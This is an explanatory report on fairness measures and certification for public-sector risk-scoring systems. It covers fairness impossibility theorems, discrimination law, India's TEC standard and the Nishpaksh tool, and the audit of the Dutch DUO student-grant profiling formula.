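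Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves, which no choice of cut-off can avoid. They define calibration strictly: of the people who score 0.3, 30 per cent in each group must be true cases. They add two balance conditions, under which true cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do all other people. Call these averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

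*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, which gives *y* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *x*).

For group A this means *y* = (1 − *x*)/9, and for group B *y* = (1 − *x*)/4. Both equations hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were the same, the two equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear.

The theorem also covers human judgement, so returning decisions to caseworkers would not resolve the conflict. Allowing small departures from the conditions would not help much either when base rates are far apart, since Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximately meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. When base rates are close, the conflict may be too small to matter. With base rates of 10 and 11 per cent, and the same PPV and TPR as before, the false positive rates would be 6.7 and 7.4 per cent.

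### Unknown outcomes

A real agency does not know which claims are incorrect until someone investigates them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If investigators check only flagged claims, they can work out what share of flags were right and compare this PPV between groups. They cannot work out the true or false positive rate, because nobody knows how many unflagged claims were incorrect. An agency could therefore have the data to test predictive parity but not the data for any of the measures that protect honest claimants.

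Treating unchecked claims as correct does not solve the problem, because in the example it would make the system appear to catch every incorrect claim in both groups. It can also create a false difference in base rates, as it did in the previous section, where investigators had checked one district more heavily than the other. Part of the conflict between measures may then come from past enforcement rather than from any difference between the claimants.

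Chouldechova raises the same doubt about crime data. In the figures available at the time, US police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, a fairness test on those records can mislead.

An agency can reduce the problem by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. In group A, a sample of 500 would contain about 23 incorrect claims. With a 95 per cent confidence interval, the estimated number of incorrect claims the system missed would range from about 240 to 560, which puts the true positive rate between 52 and 71 per cent. A larger sample would narrow the range but subject more people to an investigation that nothing in their claims had prompted.

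### Small groups and combined groups

Chance has a large effect on results for small groups. If a system flags 5 of 50 honest claimants, its measured false positive rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 21 per cent. If it flags 500 of 5,000 honest claimants, the range narrows to 9 to 11 per cent.

A fixed threshold does not account for chance. Suppose a fair process approves half of all applicants, and 50 people apply from each of two groups. About a quarter of the time, one group's approval rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ. The EEOC guidelines let regulators disregard differences based on small numbers, or look at results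 over a longer period. They also let regulators act on differences too small to breach the four-fifths threshold if they are both statistically and practically significant. Practical significance matters for national benefits because, with millions of claims, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant.

Testing combinations of characteristics can reveal unfairness that testing each characteristic separately misses. The table gives false positive rates for a system used on equal numbers of honest claimants from four groups.

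| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Ethnic minority | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Comparisons by sex and by ethnicity each show no gap, yet minority men face three times the risk that majority men do. Waller and colleagues note that the common measures handle one characteristic with two values, so a routine test would miss this. Testing every combination brings back the problem of small numbers, because two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 groups. If each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about four would fail even in a perfectly fair system.

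EU law offers little help to people disadvantaged by a combination of protected characteristics. David Parris could not secure a survivor's pension for his partner of 30 years because the scheme required couples to have formed a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Civil partnerships were not yet legal when Parris reached that age. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule which discriminates neither by age alone nor by sexual orientation alone cannot discriminate by the two combined. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) criticises the ruling for its effect on people with several protected characteristics. *It's complicated* treats the court's position on such cases as an open question.

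### What discrimination law asks

A fairness measure gives the size of a gap between groups, but a court has to decide whether that gap is unlawful. In an indirect discrimination case under EU law, the claimant has to prove the disadvantage. The body that uses the rule can then defend it by showing that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

EU law sets no general numerical threshold for how large a disadvantage must be to count as discrimination. According to Wachter and colleagues, legislators avoided strict thresholds because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, whether it affects a minority, and the country's history of injustice. Courts could therefore treat an 8-point gap in needless phone calls differently from the same gap in wrongly stopped benefits.

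Courts also decide whom to compare, and that choice can change the result. In a hiring dispute, they could compare everyone the advertisement could reach, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants. If people must claim a benefit online, a test that covers only applicants would leave out everyone who could not use the website.

A disparate impact claim under US employment law has three steps. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The four-fifths rule bears only on the first step. Waller and colleagues write that US law defines a system as unfair below 80 per cent,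 but under the EEOC text the figure is evidence, with exceptions in both directions.

Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, note that courts use such tests to decide whether a practice already in use deserves closer scrutiny, while developers use them in advance as a target for the model. A developer can adjust a model until it scores 0.81 without asking why the groups differed or whether the system predicts the right thing.

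The rule's legal future is in doubt. The Justice Department advised in June 2026 that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent, and so push them to take race into account to avoid being sued. The opinion also loosens the test for business necessity, so that a practice passes if it rationally serves a valid business purpose. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its part of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027.

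These employment rules do not directly govern benefits, but the constitutional objection would also apply to a certificate that a US agency could obtain only by adjusting decisions by race. The objection is much weaker against a certificate that requires the agency only to measure and publish the gaps.

### Whether fairness can be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue that software cannot settle whether a system discriminates under EU law. Someone has to choose the disadvantaged group, the comparison group and the size of gap that counts, and then judge whether that gap is justified. The law deliberately leaves these choices to judges, so a developer who fixes them in code takes over a decision that belongs to the courts.

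The number of available measures makes this worse. *It's complicated* describes "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever measure makes the system look fair. The agency in the opening example could truthfully advertise that its system satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity without mentioning the honest claimants in group B.

Yet Wachter and colleagues also think that courts need better statistics. People can often sense that an official is treating them worse than others, but a claimant with a high risk score does not see anyone else's score and may not know that the system exists. A comparison of groups may therefore be the only sign of discrimination. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues want courts to have the same statistical evidence in every case and the judge to decide what it means.

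The measure they propose, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals, within categories that might explain a difference. Suppose an agency refuses 20 per cent of claims for a housing supplement and 60 per cent of claims for a disability benefit. Of 1,000 men, 800 apply for the supplement and 200 for the disability benefit. Of 1,000 women, 200 apply for the supplement and 800 for the disability benefit. Women then make up 65 per cent of all refusals and 40 per cent of all approvals. Within each benefit, though, women make up the same share of refusals as of approvals, 20 per cent for the supplement and 80 per cent for the disability benefit.

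The breakdown explains the gap but doesn't necessarily justify it. If the agency demands unreasonable proof of disability, its rules may indirectly discriminate against women even though it applies the same rules to men. Choosing the categories is also a judgement, which a court can review using specific figures.

The case against automation is therefore a convincing objection to letting a threshold decide the legal question, but not a reason to stop measuring. Know-Center similarly says that certificates should tell users only that a system is "fair in the following sense" and then explain that sense. Ramadan and colleagues list what a requirement must specify before anyone can check it: the people it protects, the protected characteristics, any data whose use is justified despite an unequal effect, and the fairness measure. For example, a fraud-detection certificate could state that, in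 a random sample of claims from a given year, the false positive rates for men and women differed by no more than two percentage points at the cut-off the agency used.

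## How a fairness certificate is produced: India's standard

The standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) uses fairness measures to rate AI systems. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* describes a three-step procedure in which the assessor grades the system's risk of bias, chooses measures and thresholds, and then tests the system. Although TEC is a telecom body, its call for suggestions mentioned government organisations that use AI to deliver public services, according to Communications Today's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ML systems*.

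Organisations that wanted to follow the standard had little software to help them. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents an open-source web tool of the same name, Hindi for "impartial", that guides a user through all three steps and produces a report. Prakash and Prasad work at IIIT-Delhi, a technology university. Agarwal is the government official who led the 2022 paper that introduced the standard's two scores, the Bias Index and the Fairness Score. The tool defines the Bias Index differently from that paper, and the difference can reverse the result.

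### The questionnaire on the risk of bias

The standard uses a questionnaire to grade systems as high, medium or low risk. The grade helps determine how much test data the assessor needs, how varied it must be and how much risk is acceptable. Most benefit systems would probably count as high risk. The draft standard's description of high-risk AI included systems that significantly affect a person's eligibility for certain benefits, as quoted in *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment* (2023), comments on the draft by the software trade association BSA.

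Nishpaksh includes questions on seven domains and rates the risk in each from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The right-hand column gives example questions an assessor might ask about a benefit system.

| Domain | What the questions cover | Example for a benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How developers collected, cleaned, labelled and divided the data | Did investigators check some districts more than others? |
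| Model | Design, training, choice of inputs and performance for each group | Is nationality an input? |
| Pipeline and infrastructure | Technical faults, uncertainty, and trade-offs between efficiency and fairness | Does a faster matching method make more mistakes with some names? |
| Interface and integration | Barriers for particular groups of users | Can a blind claimant complete the form? |
| Deployment | Differences between the training data and current cases | Have the benefit rules changed since training? |
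| Human oversight | Whether staff reduce bias or add to it | Do caseworkers overrule the software equally often for each group? |
| Whole system | Error rates and users' experience from start to finish | Which groups give up before the first payment? |

These questions cover problems that a comparison of outputs would miss, such as an inaccessible form or a caseworker who never overrules a flag.

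The risk ratings are less convincing. Nishpaksh defines its risk levels mainly by how the developers worked. The risk is medium if they used standard methods without considering bias, and very low if they used validated practices to reduce bias at every stage. The definitions leave out how badly a mistake could harm the person affected, so a carefully built system that can cut off a family's food could get the lowest rating. The definition of high risk also refers to significantly unequal error rates, which an assessor may not know until the third step.

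The wording of the questionnaire can influence the answers too. India's software industry association, nasscom (2023), asked TEC to remove the notes from the draft's checklist because they might prejudice the auditor.

### Measures and thresholds

In the second step, the Nishpaksh user enters the type of model and its task, then selects measures and thresholds suited to the sector. The tool's paper lists six measures. Four are statistical parity difference, disparate impact, equal opportunity difference and average odds difference, as in the previous section. The fifth is normalised disparate impact, which is the disparate impact ratio minus 1, so that equality gives 0. The sixth expresses equalized odds as a single number:

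Equalized odds = |gap in false positive rates| + |gap in true positive rates|

The vertical bars mean that the assessor ignores minus signs, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

Even a familiar ratio needs a precise definition. Suppose an agency approves 40 per cent of claims from a privileged group and 20 per cent from an unprivileged one. Agarwal and colleagues would divide the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's and get 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the ideal of 1. Nishpaksh would divide the other way round and get 2, which is 1 away, so the same decisions would look twice as unequal.

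The thresholds involve judgement as well. Agarwal and colleagues wanted the tolerance to stay fixed so that people could compare systems, but also to be narrower where bias matters more. They noted that the US four-fifths rule allows a shortfall of 20 per cent, but used 10 per cent themselves. They did not base that figure on how much harm a gap of a given size causes. An agency certifying a benefit system would need someone to decide whether 10 per cent is acceptable when the outcome is a family's income.

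### The tests and the two scores

For the third step, the assessor needs test data that includes each person's group and the correct outcome. Nishpaksh compares the system's predictions with those outcomes and calculates the system's accuracy and fairness measures. It also uses bootstrapping to show how much the results could vary by chance. The software draws many random samples from the test data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates each measure for every sample. The spread of the results gives a 95 per cent confidence interval.

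In the procedure of Agarwal and colleagues, the assessor checks the training data before testing the trained system. If the developer refuses to share the data, the assessor skips that check and says so on the certificate. Agarwal and colleagues suggested that the law could require developers to share the data in some cases, and they recommended periodic recertification.

The assessor then calculates a Bias Index for each protected characteristic:

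Bias Index = √[sum of (measure − reference value)² ÷ number of measures]

Each measure's distance from its reference value is squared, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones. In the 2022 paper the reference value is the ideal, 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. The Fairness Score then combines the characteristics:

Fairness Score = 1 − √[sum of (Bias Index)² ÷ number of characteristics]

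In one of the paper's experiments, a model predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The Bias Index was 0.19 for race, 0.31 for sex and 0.49 for marital status. The square root of the mean of their squares is 0.35. Subtracting this from 1 gives a Fairness Score of 0.65, below the pass mark of 0.9.

Averaging across characteristics can hide a failure. If a system has a Bias Index of 0.2 for ethnicity, the only characteristic tested, its Fairness Score is 0.8. If the assessor then adds three characteristics on which the system shows no gap, the mean of the squares falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and the score rises to 0.9, which passes. Claimants from the disadvantaged ethnic group would be no better off. The system would still fail the paper's separate limit of 0.1 for each Bias Index, but a reader who sees only the overall score would miss this.

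The ratio can also outweigh the other measures in the Bias Index. In another experiment, which used data on insurance customers, the rates of the favourable outcome for men and women differed by only 3.4 percentage points, but the ratio was 0.75 because the outcome was rare for both sexes. The ratio accounted for 98 per cent of the squared distance in the Bias Index and pulled the Fairness Score down to 0.888. The system failed the paper's own pass mark, although the authors concluded that the data showed no significant sex bias. Fraud flags are often rare too, so a standard that includes the ratio must specify how much weight to give it.

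As with the four-fifths rule, the choice of favourable outcome can decide whether a fraud system passes. The table applies the 2022 paper's five measures to the fraud system from the previous section, which flags 12 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B. It gives values without minus signs and calculates ratios by dividing the lower rate by the higher.

| Distance from the ideal | Outcome is a flag | Outcome is no flag |
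|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Disparate impact | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 0.08 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.08 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bias Index | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Fairness Score | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Both columns show the same system making the same decisions, but the system passes only if "no flag" counts as the favourable outcome. The separate check on each measure would again raise a warning, because the statistical parity difference of 0.12 exceeds the tolerance of 0.10.

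### A worked example with a biased baseline

Prakash and colleagues tested Nishpaksh on three models they trained on the COMPAS reoffending data. The baseline, which they label "fair", had a constraint meant to make its predictions equally common across groups. The other two had no such constraint, and one used race-related inputs while the other used gender-related inputs.

Their paper defines the Bias Index as the distance from the baseline model's measures, not from the ideal values. It reports the individual measures but neither composite score. The last two rows below show the Bias Index calculated both ways.

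| | "Fair" baseline | Race-biased model | Gender-biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Normalised disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |
| Bias Index, distance from the baseline | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
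| Bias Index, distance from parity | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

For the race-biased model, the distances from the baseline are 0.081, 0.385, 0.132, 0.102 and 0.102. Their squares add up to 0.193. Dividing that sum by five and taking the square root gives 0.20. The same steps give 0.76 for the gender-biased model. Combining the two indices gives a Fairness Score of 0.44, or 0.68 if parity is the reference. The score is meant to describe a single system, so this combined figure only illustrates the arithmetic.

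The race-biased model is closer to parity than the "fair" baseline on all five measures. Its statistical parity difference is 0.106, against 0.187 for the baseline. Yet the baseline gets a perfect Bias Index of 0 because it is compared with itself, while the race-biased model's 0.20 is twice the limit in the 2022 paper. A model with no gaps would do even worse, because it would be 0.38 away from the baseline. If it had the same result for every characteristic, it would fail with a Fairness Score of 0.62.

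The baseline's parity difference and ratio imply that it predicted the outcome for about 44 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other. The lower rate is 57 per cent of the higher, well below the four-fifths threshold.

A baseline can still help an agency that is replacing old software see whether the new version treats groups more or less equally. But if the agency uses its existing system as the baseline for a fairness certificate, a new system with the same inequalities will get a perfect score, and one that removes them may fail. TEC's officials say in their account that the standard compares results with ideal values, as the 2022 paper does, so the fault seems to lie in the tool's formula.

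Three other details would matter to a certifier. The equalized odds figures in the results are half of what the paper's own formula gives, though correcting them changes the race index only from 0.20 to 0.21 and leaves the Fairness Score at 0.44. The paper gives a single set of baseline figures without stating whether they compare races or sexes. It also codes reoffending as 1 and calls 1 the favourable outcome. If that is right, a positive gap means that the model predicts reoffending more often for the privileged group. An assessor would have to resolve this before saying whom the system harms.

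### The report and who might issue it

Nishpaksh compiles the results into a report that follows TEC's certification template. The report has a summary that describes the model and gives its risk category, a table of the rating for each domain and the combined risk score, and a detailed section with all the answers, charts and findings. A certifier could therefore trace a poor rating to the answers behind it.

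Prakash and colleagues intend the report for both self-certification and independent audits. A developer who fills in the questionnaire, chooses the thresholds and prints the report has only made what ISO/IEC calls a declaration.

Universities could carry out the independent audits. TEC has an agreement with IIIT-Delhi on developing and evaluating fair AI systems, and the institute's Centre for Artificial Intelligence leads the work. OpenGov Asia reported that an official at the centre described academia as an impartial partner to TEC. A university laboratory has the necessary statisticians and usually has no product to sell. But it may depend on government money, as the development of Nishpaksh did, and that could be awkward when it audits a government department's system.

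### Systems outside the standard

According to IIIT-Delhi, Nishpaksh, like the TEC standard, covers only data in tables and supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases with known outcomes. A risk score trained on investigated benefit claims fits this description well, but software that only applies written eligibility rules does not. A database-matching system such as Samagra Vedika is a doubtful case because its errors arise before there is a finished table to test.

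A paper by TEC's officials proposes extending the standard to images, text and language models. Language software represents words as lists of numbers, so one test for text calculates whether the numbers for "engineer" are closer to those for "he" than to those for "she". Another version compares whole sentences. The paper also suggests having a language model write about different groups and using a second model to check whether the tone is more negative for some of them.

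Those tests detect stereotypes, but a welfare agency mainly needs to know whether the software handles people's claims differently. Another proposed method is closer to that need. The assessor changes the gendered words in a text and checks whether the model does its task equally well on both versions. For a benefit system, the assessor could submit the same letter from a man and a woman and compare the summaries that reach the caseworker. This could show, for example, that the software omits a disability more often from one version. The proposal sets no pass mark for any of these methods.

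No benefit system appears to have a public fairness certificate under the TEC standard. The only test in the Nishpaksh paper uses court data from Florida, so it does not show how well the procedure would work with Indian welfare records or with caste.

### Objections from the software industry

TEC published its draft in December 2022, and the industry's two main responses differed in tone. nasscom thought the approach was good but wanted it simpler, with a glossary and worked examples. It argued that fairness depends on the sector and the use, so TEC should test the draft with each sector's regulator. It also proposed trying the draft on the government's own tools, such as Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition to admit passengers at airports, and the software for remote income tax assessment. Such a trial would have shown early whether the method works for public decisions. nasscom also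 suggested a label based on the fairness score, to help users who know less about a product than its maker does. The label would need to show the separate measures as well, because the score changes easily with the choice of outcome.

BSA, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, objected to outside audits, a central part of the scheme. It accepted that the public should have assurance about systems that could discriminate unlawfully, but wanted developers to assess themselves. Its main argument was that AI auditing was immature. No professional body trained auditors or set their ethical rules, it said, and without good tools, the quality of an audit would probably depend on its price. BSA also feared that outside auditors might misuse sensitive personal data, and that a compulsory assessment before launch would keep companies out of the market.

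BSA's members would have to pay for and pass these audits, so the association has an interest in avoiding them. Its point about immaturity should still be taken seriously. Three years later, the first tool built for the standard came with a formula that gives better scores to systems that resemble a biased baseline. But self-assessment would not solve this, because a developer would use the same tools and formulas with no outsider to notice the error.

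BSA also objected that the draft did not separate the developer's duties from the deployer's. A developer can describe the training data but often cannot see how a customer uses the product. In a benefit system, the agency sets the cut-off and receives the complaints, so a certificate based only on the developer's test could leave out the decisions that matter most to claimants.

The draft also allowed for the possibility that regulators in some sectors would require certification by outside auditors. BSA complained that this would undermine a voluntary standard. Certification could therefore become compulsory in one sector, such as welfare, without a general law on AI.

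BSA also urged TEC to follow international standards, and India is now adopting some. In September 2025, the Bureau of Indian Standards, the country's national standards body, issued *Draft IS/ISO/IEC TR 24027* (2025), an Indian edition of the international technical report on bias in AI systems. The TEC standard is more specific, with a score and a pass mark, and the two could coexist.

### India's draft rules of late 2026

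The government has not made fairness testing compulsory. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* of February 2026 include fairness and equity among their seven principles, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). India has no single law on AI, and the government did not then think it needed one for all sectors.

That position changed in October. On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days that would form the basis for AI regulation, and said that industry would have to do much of the regulating, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). Two weeks later, he said that the risks of AI now justified a law, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. The paper missed its deadline,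 and the ministry attributed the delay to recent progress in AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December.

One plan from the October announcement could affect benefit systems sooner. The government intends to let only companies on an approved list bid for AI projects in central and state departments. If it made fairness certificates a condition for winning these contracts, the TEC standard would become compulsory in practice for much public software. Approving companies would not be enough by itself, because the same company can build both fair and unfair systems. The certificate condition also would not cover software that departments build themselves.

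The telecom regulator, TRAI, published its own draft AI guidelines on 30 October. Operators would have to adopt an AI policy approved by their board, classify their systems by risk, provide human oversight and report serious incidents. They would be responsible for the results of their AI even if they bought it from someone else. Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026) lists bias among the risks TRAI named, but mentions no fairness test or certificate. The TEC standard, which telecom engineers wrote, therefore seems to remain optional even in the telecom sector.

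### What other AI certificates cover

Other certificates with "AI" in the title cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001, which Agarwal and Nene describe as the first management system standard for AI, applies to an organisation's management system, that is, the policies, responsibilities and checks it uses to control its work. An auditor certifying an agency would examine whether it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems, but would not have to show that a particular fraud model has similar error rates for men and women.

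IEEE CertifAIEd is a programme for certifying the ethics of AI. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) sets out the programme's criteria on bias. These apply to both systems and the organisations behind them, and cover what encourages harmful bias and what prevents it. IEEE also certifies individual professionals under the same name, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a CertifAIEd employee even if none of its products had been assessed.

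| Certificate | Who or what receives it | What it would show about a benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| TEC standard | A system that learns from tables | The gaps between groups on the chosen measures and test data |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | That the agency or supplier has procedures for managing its AI |
| IEEE CertifAIEd for products | A system | That the system met IEEE's ethical criteria when assessed |
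| IEEE CertifAIEd for professionals | A person | Nothing directly, only that the holder has relevant training |

IEEE's separate standard on algorithmic bias helps developers certify how they worked to address and remove bias, according to StandICT.eu's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations*. That record would help a court decide whether an agency took reasonable care. But a claimant who wants to know whether the software wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others would still need the error rates for each group, and an assessor cannot calculate those without knowing which group each person belongs to.

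## Testing for bias when data on ethnicity or disability are missing

Many agencies do not know a claimant's ethnicity or whether the claimant has a disability. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, point out that EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The restriction does not cover age and sex, so an assessor can usually compare those groups directly. To test for bias on the restricted characteristics, the assessor has to get the data elsewhere or test without them.

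The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, did not record students' migration background. From 2012 to 2023 it used a formula to help decide which students to check for misuse of a grant for those living away from their parents. The formula scored more than 350,000 students, and its discriminatory effect went unnoticed for over ten years. Investigators later tried several ways to measure it.

### How DUO scored students

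The formula used a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Age and distance together were worth up to 120 points, and teenagers registered close to their parents got the most. In some cases, DUO added points for students who had left home long before. DUO then multiplied the total by a factor for education, from 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses to 0.8 for university.

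A score of 60 or more meant high risk. A 21-year-old living three kilometres from their parents started with 65 points. The score rose to 78 (high risk) if they were on one of the lowest vocational courses and fell to 52 (medium risk) if they were at university. DUO's staff then went through the list and chose whom to check with a home visit.

### Totals from the statistics office

Statistics Netherlands knows where residents and their parents were born. In 2024 it linked this information to DUO's records and returned only totals, such as the number of students in each risk category who had a non-European background. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

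*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an analysis of these totals by the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, compares students of Dutch origin with students who were born outside Europe or had a parent born there. In 2014 the formula was twice as likely to rate the second group high-risk. Staff were 6.2 times as likely to choose students in that group for a check, and those students were three times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse.

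The formula disadvantaged students with a non-European background mainly through type of education and distance from their parents' home. In 2014, 63 per cent of students on the lowest vocational courses had such a background, against 13 per cent at university. These students also more often lived near their parents. They tended to be older, which worked in their favour, but not enough to cancel the other two effects.

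Staff added to the disparity by choosing students with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin, even among students the formula rated high-risk. Certifying the software alone would not have revealed this. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials, but noted that their instructions, such as to skip student houses, could have caused the difference.

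However, the totals imply that in 2014 DUO found misuse in about 60 per cent of visits to students with a non-European background, but only about one in six visits to everyone else. More frequent checks would explain why DUO found more cases in the first group, but not why it found misuse in a larger share of visits. These students may have misused the grant more often, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. Algorithm Audit could not tell, because DUO's random samples were too small and there were no data for examining the visits themselves.

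Totals can also hide a disparity inside a broad group. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating. DUO's formula gave no points to anyone whose parents' address was unknown, which was common among refugees and other immigrants, but children of non-European immigrants were overrepresented in the high-risk categories. The statistics office counts immigrants' grandchildren as Dutch, so its totals cannot be used to tell whether DUO treated them differently.

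### Surveys, names, postcodes and synthetic data

An agency without access to such a register could ask claimants to state their ethnicity or disability in a voluntary survey. The main error comes from who chooses to answer. Suppose the agency has investigated 200 of 1,000 minority claimants and 100 of 1,000 others. If a quarter of the investigated minority claimants answer, and half of everyone else does, the survey will show investigation rates of 11 per cent for minority claimants and 10 per cent for others, although the true rate for minority claimants is 20 per cent.

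Informal counts have a similar weakness. According to Algorithm Audit, lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had defended against DUO, or 97.6 per cent, had a migration background. Official totals later showed that 79 to 85 per cent of students who lodged objections had a non-European background. The figures cover different people and use different definitions, so the gap between them does not measure error. The lawyers' count was a good reason to investigate, but it covered only their clients and could not show how DUO treated students in general.

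Assessors can also guess a person's group from a surname or neighbourhood. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If a system flags 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another of the same size, and the assessor assigns a fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates will be 26 and 14 per cent.

Guessing ethnicity from an address can instead exaggerate a gap when the system also uses the address. Suppose two districts have 1,000 claimants each, and the system flags 30 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second, whatever their ethnicity. If minorities make up 60 per cent of the first district and 20 per cent of the second, the true flag rates are 25 per cent for minorities and 17 per cent for everyone else. An assessor who counts everyone in the first district as minority and everyone in the second as majority will report a gap of 20 points instead of 8.

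The consultancy PwC used migration statistics by postcode to examine DUO's checks. It considered it plausible that DUO had checked applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more than their risk scores warranted, but could not determine whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way. After the official totals arrived, the education minister wrote that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

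Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. They protect privacy, but they can reproduce a link between ethnicity and living near one's parents only if someone has measured that link in real people. Otherwise the test result depends on what the designer assumed. Synthetic data are more useful for Quiniou's test, which changes one personal detail at a time.

### Searching for clusters

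Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, tested a method that needs no data on protected groups. It searches for clusters of similar people whom a system treats differently from everyone else.

1. Start with all students in one cluster and note whether the formula rated each of them high-risk.
2. Pick the cluster in which this rating varies most.
3. Split it in two by grouping students with similar education, age and distance from their parents.
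4. Keep the split if both parts are above a minimum size.
5. Repeat with clusters not yet tried until no further split is possible.
6. Assign students whose records played no part in the search to the nearest cluster, and test whether each cluster's high-risk rate differs from the rate outside it.

A method that looks for differences will find some by chance, so the researchers set aside 20 per cent of the students for testing. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing several clusters.

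The audit covered 298,882 students who received the grant in 2014 or 2019. For 2014, the researchers left out 34,050 students whose risk was unknown and found three clusters among the remaining 214,599.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical student | At university, far from parents | In higher professional education | In vocational education, near parents |
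| Rated high-risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The researchers estimated the last row afterwards from the official totals to check the method. For 2019, they found two clusters with a similar pattern. In one, the formula rated 46 per cent of people high-risk, and an estimated 36 per cent had a non-European background. In the other, it rated 17 per cent high-risk, and an estimated 14 per cent had a non-European background.

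The match with the official data supports the method less than it first appears to. The search used the same three characteristics as the formula, so it was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents had high scores, which the formula already showed. The connection with migration came from the statistics office. Cluster 3 also contained only about a third of the scored students with a non-European background.

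The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run on the same students, Algorithm Audit used a minimum cluster size of 25,000, and the cluster with the most high-risk ratings contained only students on the higher vocational courses. It left out the lowest courses, where a non-European background was most common. In the later study of 2014, the researchers tried no minimum below 5,000, so a smaller group, such as students with a particular disability, could not have formed its own cluster.

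Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, which seems right. The method would be more useful for a learned model that nobody can interpret than for a one-page formula.

### Refunds and compensation

The education minister stopped the selection process after press reports in June 2023, and DUO switched to random checks. The government apologised in March 2024. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament from the education ministry, explains why the state could not defend the old process. Random samples from 2014 and 2017 had shown that age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance predicted misuse somewhat, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.

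In October 2024 a court ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because indirect discrimination had affected the selection. The minister expected other judges to agree and decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from 2012 to June 2023. The reversal would affect about 10,000 students and cost more than €47 million, plus administration. The minister accepted that some students who had deliberately misused the grant would also get their money back.

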